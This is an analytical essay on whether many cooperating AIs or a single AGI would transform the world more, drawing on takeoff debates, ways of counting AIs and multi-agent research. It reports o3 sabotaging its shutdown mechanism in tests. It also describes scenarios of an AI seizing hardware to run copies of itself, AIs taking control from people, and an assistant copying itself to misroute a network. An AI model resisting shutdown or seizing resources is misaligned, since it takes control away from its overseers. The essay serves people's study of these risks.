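# Would many cooperating superintelligences change the world more than a single AGI?

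## What counts as one AI, and what counts as many?

AI researchers disagree about how many systems it would take to transform the world. Some think one sufficiently capable AI could do it alone. Others think it would take a large population of AIs working together, much as human science and industry needed millions of people. In the late 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a single intelligence that quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the debate's vocabulary, recounts the economist Robin Hanson's objection that no one project was likely to pull so far ahead of the rest. The phrase "one AI" has since become harder to use, because developers run many copies of a single model at once, pass work between different models and send copies out in teams. Anyone who takes up the question now has to say what they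 are counting.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI about as capable as a single human across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines that level as the median person's. This standard is lower than it may sound, since experts do far better than the median in their own fields. Current models already beat people at many tasks without being general, so the first AGI will be superhuman at some tasks.

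A superintelligence, or ASI, outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it excels only at the board game Go. As a benchmark, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence has to beat such groups reliably, and in something like a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with newer technology they might first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem.

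Simple arithmetic shows roughly how far apart the two levels are. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 expert-years. Doing that work in one year would take 200,000 expert-level AIs at human speed, or 20,000 running ten times as fast, even if the work could be divided perfectly among them, which is rarely possible. The gap is wider still for an AGI at the level of the median person.

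Genewein and colleagues' definition allows that a single superintelligence may be a collective of millions of instances, or running copies of a model. They set a high bar for superintelligence partly to avoid drawing a line between individuals and collectives. They also find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to the step from AGI to superintelligence. This approach is sensible for forecasting what AI will be able to do, but it makes it harder to answer whether many systems achieve more than one, because the same million instances can be counted as "many AGIs" or as "one superintelligence".

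In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence by the source of their extra ability. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom expects the three forms to suit different tasks at first but to end up able to do the same things, because any of them could eventually build the others.

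*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to that chapter, illustrates the difference with the task of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times the speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. The guide also questions whether collective intelligence is a separate kind, since it looks like a means of being faster or better. That seems right as a point about ability, but unlike speed or quality, which a single mind can have, collective intelligence requires multiple members, which makes the number of minds part of the idea of superintelligence.

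### Takeoff, and how many powers it leaves

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. It is usually called an intelligence explosion when AI drives the process by improving AI research, so that progress keeps accelerating. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen ways of measuring its pace. Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes, hours or days. His takeoff ends when AI is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined, which is well above the DeepMind bar. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Two forecasters can therefore expect the same events and still disagree about whether the takeoff is fast.

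An outcome is unipolar if one AI system or group ends up with decisive power, and multipolar if several do. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define the "polarity problem" as estimating how likely a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. One route to such an outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.

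*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a set of values that everyone has come to share. A singleton may also contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The number of AIs in a world therefore doesn't determine how many separate powers it has. A world with a billion AIs can be a singleton, while a world with two evenly matched rivals is not one.

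### Four answers to "how many?"

An agent is an AI instance that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to results. Several agents working on one task make an agent team, and the press often calls large teams swarms. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), gives a fictional example of such a team. In 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's models and work alongside a cluster of small open-source agents that probe the router. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody will take responsibility for the instance that authorised the routing. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one AI or as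 eighteen.

If we count models, there is only one AI. A model is a set of trained weights, the numbers that fix how a neural network responds, and all eighteen share the same set. This count is easy to make, and it matters because a blind spot in the weights appears in every copy. It fits less well with how companies now serve AI, since a single conversation may pass through two models, for instance when a system switches from a standard model to one that reasons at length.

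Counting running instances gives eighteen, the closest figure to a headcount of workers. The hardware is little help in counting them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that one chip can process many conversations in parallel, and one conversation can run across many chips. To handle conversations that switch between models, the philosopher David Chalmers counts threads. A thread is a chain of instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before.

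Arbel and colleagues want the law to count AIs by their sets of goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes. Only punishing both will then deter them, so for the law's purposes they are one agent. Copies of an AI could resemble either pair.

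Which pair they resemble is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence so far. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend concern to their copies. They may be right, but the researchers also told the models that the shutdown was permanent, which could explain the change by itself.

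Copies also don't have to start with the same goals. *The Pando Problem* points out that developers can fine-tune the same base model into distinctly different characters. The experiments behind *The Artificial Self* found that telling an AI what to identify with, such as its weights, its persona or a single conversation, can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. The number of goal sets in a population might therefore change overnight even if the number of machines doesn't.

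The remaining option is to count AIs by their owners. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity, as opposed to the "thick" identity of a coherent set of goals. It ties every action by an AI to a human who can answer for it, roughly as banks must identify their customers. By this count, the assistant, its copies and perhaps the whole ensemble belong to one householder, unless a court decides that the developers were in charge. *The Artificial Self* lists six possible units, while Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) propose four levels in *Counting (on) large language models*. They object that much of the literature assumes an answer without a framework for counting.

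The differences are easier to see by comparing two cases, each with a million running instances. In the first, one company runs them all, using a single model. In the second, five companies each run 200,000 instances of their own model.

| Unit | One company, one model | Five companies, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| Running instances | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sets of goals | anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 | anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 |
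| Owners | 1 | 5 |

If the five models are as good as the one, both populations should get through about the same amount of routine work. But a flaw in the single model affects all million instances, whereas a flaw in one of the five leaves 800,000 unaffected, unless the companies trained on such similar data that the other models share it. One board of directors also controls every instance in the first case, while no single board does in the second. These two differences can occur separately. If all five companies licensed the same model, control would be divided among them, but a flaw in the model would still affect every instance.

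Goals make it hard to say what counts as one AI. A single company's instances may work at cross-purposes for a million customers, with one drafting a lawsuit while another drafts the defence. Five companies' models may have much the same goals after similar training. A reader's comment on Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* offers two tests for telling one AI from several. Under the first, a system is several AIs if its parts have different final goals, so that game theory describes their dealings with each other. Under the second, it is several if cutting every cable between two halves of the system would leave each half still pursuing something. A million instances with a common goal count as one AI on the first test and as many on the second.

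### Separating number from ability

The report's question compares many superintelligences with one human-level system, so it varies both the number of AIs and their capability. This makes it close to a loaded question, because the answer could be yes even if the number of AIs made no difference. A grid of number against capability separates the two.

| | Human-level ability | Superintelligent ability |
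|---|---|---|
| One system | One AGI | One superintelligence |
| Many systems | Many AGIs | Many superintelligences |

Moving along a row changes only ability, and moving down a column changes only number. The original question runs from corner to corner, and it breaks into two steps. Write W for how much the systems in a cell would change the world:

W(many ASIs) − W(one AGI) = [W(one ASI) − W(one AGI)] + [W(many ASIs) − W(one ASI)]

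The first bracket is what greater ability adds, and the second is what greater number adds once the ability is there. One could equally go from one AGI to many AGIs and then to many superintelligences, which may attribute different shares of the change to ability and number. If going from one superintelligence to ten adds more than going from one AGI to ten, number and ability reinforce each other. If it adds less, the first superintelligence may already have done most of what the other nine could do. Comparing many AGIs with one superintelligence is closer to a choice a developer might face, between paying for more copies and paying for a better model.

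The grid only works if each cell measures the ability of the same unit that it counts. A well-coordinated team of a million AGIs can go down as a million AGIs or, if the team as a whole clears the DeepMind bar, as one superintelligence. To call it a million superintelligences would be to count the members and measure the team. How well the members coordinate is a third variable, and it has no axis here: a million AGIs that never exchange a message sit in the same cell as a million that share every result. (When a team has beliefs and aims of its own, distinct from its members', philosophers speak of group agency.)

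A fair test also holds total computing power fixed. A million instances need far more chips than one, so some of the apparent benefit of having many may come from the extra computing power. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this point about today's agent teams, whose reported gains often come with extra computation. At equal computing budgets, a single agent could match or beat the teams on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. *PACE* (2026) separates the possible sources of a team's gain into coordination between agents, extra attempts at the same problem and longer thinking. Under the fixed-computing rule, one superintelligence in the grid gets all the hardware that many would have shared, which it could use to run faster, think for longer or be a larger model.

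In his essay, Ngo compares a collective with a single AGI that can do just as much intellectual work, and asks which would be easier to interpret or retrain. This is a good comparison for questions about safety, but it cannot show which of the two would achieve more, because it assumes they are equally capable.

Holding computing power fixed can show which use of the chips is better, but it will also understate how much more a growing population of AIs could do. In practice, the number of AIs will probably rise because computing power does. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. If that trend continued for ten more years, developers could run about ten billion instances for every one they can run today.

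## Could a single system be enough?

The classic case for a single system comes from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could then design a better one still, and people would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

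Turing had expected something similar. In 1951 he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Good (1962) had also sketched a more practical route. Builders would first make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach that of a baby, and slightly more again to reach the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Because the new machine would be larger, somebody would have to supply more hardware.

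### From a better design to a decisive lead

The explosion follows only if each gain in ability is enough to find the next one, although Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow. If every improvement is much harder to find than the last, a machine could be excellent at designing machines and still progress slowly. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis: within some class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

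Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares AI self-improvement to a pile of uranium, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each neutron leads on average to less than one more, the reaction dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction grows steadily, and if it leads to many more, the reaction explodes. Yudkowsky describes a future for each case. In the "intelligence fizzle", millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one, so each tenfold increase in their number adds the same small amount. In the "combustion", AI gradually speeds up a world economy that no single AI dominates. One AI pulls ahead of the rest only in the "explosion".

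Yudkowsky expects the explosion because an AI could reinvest its gains in faster processing, a larger mind or better algorithms, whereas people invented writing, science and computers with the same kind of neurons running at the same speed. He also argues that evolution did not need ten times as long for each successive advance in hominid intelligence. In 2008 blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson had already objected that a human brain only four times the size of a chimpanzee's was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. That objection seems right. Evolution and engineering also find improvements in very different ways, so steady progress in evolution is weak evidence that engineering would progress steadily.

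Even a real intelligence explosion could involve many AIs. Yudkowsky expected only one because he thought AIs would find it hard to share what they learned. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, they in effect store their thoughts in different languages, even if they run the same source code. He expected that trading code improvements would be similarly hard. Each project would then keep its own gains and build on them, and the first to improve itself quickly would leave the rest behind.

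Ability alone does not give a system a decisive strategic advantage, the lead that would allow world domination. A superintelligence with an equally able rival would not have this advantage, and one that had it might choose not to use it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the outcome depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. If the runner-up is six months behind and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. If the takeoff lasts five years, both go through most of it together. In Yudkowsky's most extreme local scenario, a seven-day lead grows during the takeoff until the leader can shut down its competitors.

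The leader also needs some way to act on the world. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that works out how to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since solved much of the structure-prediction problem, but no such factories have followed. Designing a working molecular machine is much harder than predicting the shape of a known protein. The route may still be possible, but it has more obstacles than the example suggests.

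### How far one human-level mind would get

None of this applies to a single AGI that stays at human level. Take a project that occupies 10,000 experts for ten years, which is at the low end of the groups that a superintelligence has to beat under the DeepMind definition. The project takes 100,000 expert-years. One human-level mind running 100 times faster than a person supplies 100 expert-years per calendar year, so it would need a thousand years, even if it matched every one of the experts in their own field. In general:

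time = 100,000 expert-years ÷ (number of minds × speed relative to a person)

| Who does the work | Time, if the work divides perfectly |
|---|---|
| 10,000 people | 10 years |
| One AGI at human speed | 100,000 years |
| One AGI at 100 times human speed | 1,000 years |
| One AGI at 1,000,000 times human speed | about 5 weeks |
| 1,000 AGIs at 100 times human speed | 1 year |

The million-fold speed comes from the debate, where Yudkowsky argued that physics should allow a brain to run that fast because neurons are much slower than transistors. He gave no design for such a machine.

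The lone AGI should need at most a thousand years, because that figure counts every hour the experts worked as necessary, and some of those hours may have duplicated other experts' work. The experts finished in ten years, so the longest chain of steps that had to be done in order took at most ten years. A mind running 100 times faster could complete that chain in about 37 days, which would be enough if all the work outside the chain was duplication. Otherwise the AGI would need longer, up to a thousand years, depending on how much of the experts' parallel work was necessary.

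Yudkowsky thinks much of the experts' time is wasted. Scientists spend years in school learning what others already know, communicate through the narrow channel of speech, sleep, and spend many of their working hours on things other than their problem. He also thinks science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra people. He argued in the debate that 10,000 researchers working for a year cannot replace 100 working for a century, although both groups put in 10,000 researcher-years. But the waste would have to be enormous for a lone AGI to match the experts. If nine-tenths of their hours were useless, the AGI at 100 times human speed would still need a century to do the rest.

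A single better mind may beat many weaker ones working together. Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a "World Team" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the effort. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, yet Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Kasparov was reading the team's public forum during the game, which weakens the evidence considerably. Chess also suits a single strong mind because the players have to settle on one move at a time. Building a chip factory involves thousands of separate jobs, and doing one of them brilliantly doesn't get the others done.

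So one AGI would have to become better, much faster or many before it could do the work of a large organisation.

### One set of goals, many copies

In the classic argument, a single AI may become many. Yudkowsky's AI buys or steals access to orders of magnitude more hardware early in its rise. He prefers the word "agency" to "agent" because it includes well-coordinated groups, and he notes that a World Team of AIs could have copied chess skills from one member to another. In the 2008 debate, he mostly pictured extra hardware as making one brain bigger. With today's models, loading the same weights onto new machines is quicker than training a larger model, so an AI that seized a data centre would probably begin by filling it with copies of itself.

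"One system" therefore often means one set of goals, however many instances pursue it. A thousand copies of the AGI at 100 times human speed could finish the 100,000 expert-years in a year, if the work divided perfectly. Counting each copy separately would make this an example of what many systems can do, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom would still call it one system if the copies had the same goals. Bostrom sees shared goals as an advantage over human organisations, where managers must spend effort keeping members with their own interests in line.

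That proviso is also a premise, which Yudkowsky lists among the conditions for a takeoff by a single project: the AI must be able to spread onto more hardware and still pursue coherent overall goals. He describes the opposite extreme as well, in which large AIs communicate internally so slowly that they split into pieces with local goals. He doubts that this is inevitable, because insects in a colony and neurons in a brain, whose genes succeed or fail together, don't seem to fight in this way. But an AI's copies may not keep a common goal through months of separate work, even if they share the same weights.

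### Can one project outrun everybody else?

Hanson's main objection was that improvement comes from a whole economy. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computers, and his team set out to do that. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

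Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged, so Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the feedback was too weak to count. Hanson replied by asking how many powerful ideas about designing minds are left for an AI to find. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and he thought even this was nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating knowledge and small components, the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead.

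In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Kaj Sotala sets out two related arguments. J. Storrs Hall points out that while an AI is improving itself, everybody else is improving too. The AI does better to work on what it is best at and buy the rest than to reinvent every technology alone. Magnus Vinding argues that a tribe of thirty humans without inherited knowledge has about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. People became powerful because millions of them accumulated knowledge together, and much of that knowledge exists only as habits and know-how, such as knowing which handles to turn on an oil rig. An AI would have to match the abilities of this whole society, and the easiest way to acquire them would be to work with that society.

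Hall's argument still allows for a very fast takeoff. He suggests a community of AIs that grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to 5 billion in ten years, more than tripling every year. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, likewise outlines a case in which a set of AI systems takes control from people, rapidly or by gradually gathering resources, without any one system having to beat the others.

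The best reply to the economic objection is that an AI project could expand in ways no firm can. A company that needs a thousand more engineers has to find, hire and train them. An AI with the right skill can copy it to every machine it controls, and can rent more machines if it can pay for them. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as all of humanity applies to the problems that matter. This is closer to a guess than a measurement, because it depends on his low estimate of human efficiency and on AI having efficient algorithms.

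Trade with humans might also stop being attractive to an AI. Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person and wants an hour's work done. Waiting for a human to do it would feel like a month and a half, compared with an hour for another digital mind. He also expects businesses to install sensors and reorganise themselves so that AI can learn what only their workers used to know. He is probably right that little of this knowledge will remain exclusive to humans. But other people own those sensors, so an AI that depends on them has to work with the economy while it learns. It could also trade with everyone and still end up dominant, because a deal can be the best option for both sides and still benefit one more than the other.

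But easy copying also helps rivals, because a competitor who obtains a skill gains the same advantage. Yudkowsky's case for one winner therefore depends on skills moving freely within a project but hardly at all between projects.

### How the premises have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate, compares the two men's predictions with what happened. Hanson had expected AI designs to converge as the technology matured, and they did. Most of the field settled on neural networks, and largely on a single design, the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, language and images. Developers can also merge two fine-tuned versions of an image generator by averaging their weights. Sharing improvements between AI systems turned out to be much less of a problem than Yudkowsky feared.

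Yudkowsky did better on other questions, because Hanson thought highly of Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and put slightly better odds on scanned human brains arriving before hand-coded AI. Overall, Hanson comes out modestly ahead in the review. But it covers only events on the way to superintelligence, which don't test whether a self-improving AI would undergo an intelligence explosion.

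A common design also doesn't guarantee that ideas spread. People shared most of these advances by publishing them, but one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a single winner is that the leading projects keep most of their research to themselves. A company that keeps a breakthrough secret could recreate the isolation that he had wrongly expected from incompatible designs. His view had shifted somewhat by 2013, when the faster progress of open-source chess programs persuaded him that a takeoff spread across many AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

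Computing power has mattered much more than he expected. In 2008 he guessed that a roughly human-level mind might run on a desktop computer of the time. The review dates modern deep learning from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose performance depended on graphics chips, and reports that the computing power used for training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. This makes a surprise takeoff from somebody's basement unlikely. A large company is a more plausible source, because it would already own enough hardware to run many copies. It would also depend on chip makers, power suppliers and customers, which restores much of the economy Hanson described.

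A single project running many copies of an AI could transform the world without a partner of equal ability if each improvement makes the next one achievable, the project can keep its methods private, and the copies keep working towards the same goals. A lone human-level mind running at 100 times human speed could not do this unless nearly all the work of large human organisations is duplication. Nobody has yet observed an AI improving itself without human help for long enough to show how quickly the returns shrink.

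## Why might it take many?

A lone AGI that stayed at human level would need a great many copies to match a large organisation. Some writers expect groups of AIs to matter more than any single model, however good. In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, the mathematician Giansiracusa (2026) argues that the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together. Writers give four arguments for this view: human power came from culture and cooperation, specialists who each know different things outperform one generalist, parallel work overcomes limits of time and memory, and diverse minds search more widely. They often treat these as one argument, although the four don't all require the same kind of population.

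### Culture and cooperation

Like Vinding, Ngo argues in his essay on collective AGI that humans dominate chimpanzees because of the culture that millions of people built up together. He expects AI to develop similarly even if developers train only one AGI, because they will want to run many copies of it to do more work and have those copies share what they learn.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that each past leap in intelligence came from a new and larger social unit, while the individual brain stayed much as it was. Primate intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding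 what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than he was. Evans and colleagues conclude that the picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next intelligence explosion to grow out of eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions.

This history is good evidence about creatures whose brains nobody can redesign. A Sumerian city couldn't give its scribe a bigger brain or make him think ten times faster, so it could only improve by organising better. AI developers can improve the individual as well as the organisation. Evans and colleagues say their conclusion holds if AI follows the path of earlier evolutionary transitions and if intelligence is inherently social, but "almost certainly" is too strong for a claim that depends on two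 such conditions.

An AI also starts with a culture, unlike Vinding's tribe of thirty, because developers train language models on much of what people have written. A single copy therefore begins with a large part of an inheritance that took millions of people to build. The political scientist Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, would object to calling this an individual intelligence. He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe AI as a condensate of human culture, made from written knowledge frozen at the time of training. If they are right, one model may not be able to extend its inherited culture alone. Extending it takes experiments, disagreements and people who use the results. That requires a community, though its other members could be human.

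### Specialists and scattered knowledge

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), describes a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that together have general intelligence, although none of them is an AGI. In their example, four agents produce a financial analysis. One coordinates the others, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find the trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

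The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a similar idea earlier, in his 2019 model Comprehensive AI Services. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, Drexler thinks superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many modular services than from a single agent. Each service has a bounded task, such as translating a document, and no wider goals, and only the collection as a whole has general capabilities.

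Tomašev and colleagues base their economic argument on cost and dispersed knowledge. The best available model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates a market for huge numbers of specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. Progress then depends on whether agents can find, understand and pay each other, so shared communication standards might matter as much as new skills. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) also expect economic transformation to depend on coordination thresholds as well as on how skilled AI is.

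A patchwork AGI might also arrive without anyone noticing. Its skills could accumulate gradually, or a better coordinator could suddenly make an existing network much more capable. Because developers test models one at a time, they could miss either change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across enough fields to count as general. People could be part of such a network too, for instance by doing physical jobs the agents assign.

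The financial example is weaker support than it first seems, because the four agents need each other mainly for their different tools. One capable agent with the search engine, the document reader and the ability to run code could write the report alone. Lack of skill is also becoming a weaker reason to divide work. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models failed at software tasks longer than about three hours. Genewein and colleagues now cite the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks.

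The argument from cost will still hold as models improve, because using the most powerful system to sort email will always be wasteful. It explains why there will be many AIs, but it doesn't show that many are needed to change the world.

Economists have long argued that no central planner can gather what millions of people know about their own trades and towns. Much of that knowledge is hard to put into words, and people are slow to pass it on. An AI company, though, could run the same model in every hospital and warehouse and have the instances report back. Tomašev and colleagues list the advantages such a collective would have: its members could communicate at very high bandwidth, be copies of one model, and deal directly with a coordinator rather than through layers of managers. So scattered knowledge is a reason to run instances in many places, but they could all share one set of weights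 and one owner.

### Time and memory

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Tomašev and colleagues count this among the limits a group can overcome. If a project's records run to a billion words and each agent can hold a million, a thousand agents could each read a thousandth of the records and write a 1,000-word summary. The summaries would total a million words, just within a coordinating agent's limit.

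This saves a lot of time, but the coordinator sees only one word for every thousand in the records. If a remark in one agent's share explains a puzzle in another's, the team will miss the connection unless both make it into the summaries. One agent working alone could read the thousand shares in turn and write the same summaries, but it would lose the same details and take about a thousand times as long. The team also saves time when the coordinator has questions, because its members still have their shares in mind, while the lone agent would have to reread them. With good notes and enough time, a single agent can work through more material than it can hold at once.

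In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technologist Naam (2026) similarly distinguishes speed from intelligence. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but he thinks they do much less to help AI solve harder problems. He admits that the experimental evidence so far is thinner than he would like, but based on it, he finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

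Speed alone could still transform the world. If a population of AIs did a century of ordinary medical research in a year, the effects would be enormous, even if human experts could eventually have done all of it themselves. Naam's distinction matters more for research that depends on a few very difficult ideas, where a thousand agents may all get stuck at the same point.

### A wider search

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that deep breakthroughs will come from varied groups of AI agents rather than a single superintelligent one. They reason that a varied group considers more hypotheses, keeps unpopular ones alive for longer, and can include both cautious and bold members. A single researcher finds it hard to be both, because caution keeps work close to established results and boldness often leads to mistakes.

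The bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers is an example of an unpopular hypothesis that turned out to be right. For decades, researchers had two explanations for ulcers, excess acid and bacterial infection. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and most of the field dropped the idea. A few dissenters kept working on it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. If every researcher had responded to the 1954 study in the same way, they might have abandoned the right answer.

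Singer and Garzino Demo base a more general argument on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In Hong and Page's model, each problem solver has a few rules for improving a solution and stops when none of them helps. In a group, when one member is stuck, another continues from the same place, so the group stops only at a solution that no member can improve. The best individual solvers tend to use similar rules and get stuck in the same places. Under the theorem's conditions, a large enough group picked at random from a varied pool will therefore beat a group of the best individuals.

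A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that each of ten solvers would get stuck at half of all the tempting wrong answers. If their blind spots are independent, the share that stops all ten is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about one wrong answer in a thousand. If the ten solvers are copies with the same blind spots, half of the wrong answers still stop them all.

The theorem holds only if the problem is hard enough that no solver always finds the best answer alone, and if, for every answer short of the best, someone in the pool can improve on it. The solvers must also agree on which of two answers is better. This last condition failed in the ulcer case, where researchers disagreed for decades about which explanation the evidence supported.

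In the model, a single mind could also do just as well. One solver that knew all ten solvers' rules would never get stuck where the group could make progress. Singer and Garzino Demo are right that the benefits of diversity don't depend on anything specifically human. But the benefits don't obviously depend on separate minds either, because in the model they come from a variety of methods.

Diversity also conflicts with some of the other reasons for wanting many AIs. Copies of one model are easy to make and coordinate, but they are the least likely to notice each other's mistakes. Agents with different training should try a wider range of approaches, but they may misunderstand each other and are more likely to have different aims. A developer who wants both benefits has to decide how much ease of coordination to give up for diversity.

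### Arguments inside a single model

An experiment on reasoning models tests whether variety requires separate AIs. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, suspected that these chains work partly because they resemble a debate between people with different views. Two of the researchers, Evans and Agüera y Arcas, also wrote the *Science* essay, where the experiment is their main evidence about present-day AI.

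The team compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built from the same starting points, using 8,262 problems from standard tests of logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the answers and marked passages that resembled conversation. Its judgements agreed fairly well with a human rater's. The team compared the models problem by problem and adjusted for length, since a longer text has more room for every behaviour. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, in the share of texts that contained each behaviour.

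| Behaviour in the chain of thought | DeepSeek-R1, compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B, compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The ordinary models rarely did this, whether they had 8 billion or 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 did it more on harder problems. On one chemistry question, it corrected itself partway through, noting that the compound wasn't benzene, and then considered other possible reactions. DeepSeek-V3 answered the same question without correcting itself and got it wrong.

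Training may have produced the internal debate and the better answers separately, so this kind of comparison can't show that the debate causes the better answers. Kim and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, and the model's accuracy improved. In the second, they trained small models on an arithmetic game, rewarding them only for correct answers in the right format. A model with no training in debate began to question itself and shift perspective. Models that had first practised on dialogues improved faster than those that had practised on monologues, particularly early in training.

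These results are decent evidence that arguing with itself helps a model reason. But the further tests used models with 3 billion or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Part of the benefit was also indirect, because the conversational style led the models to check their work and revisit mistakes, and dialogue may simply be a quick way to learn those habits.

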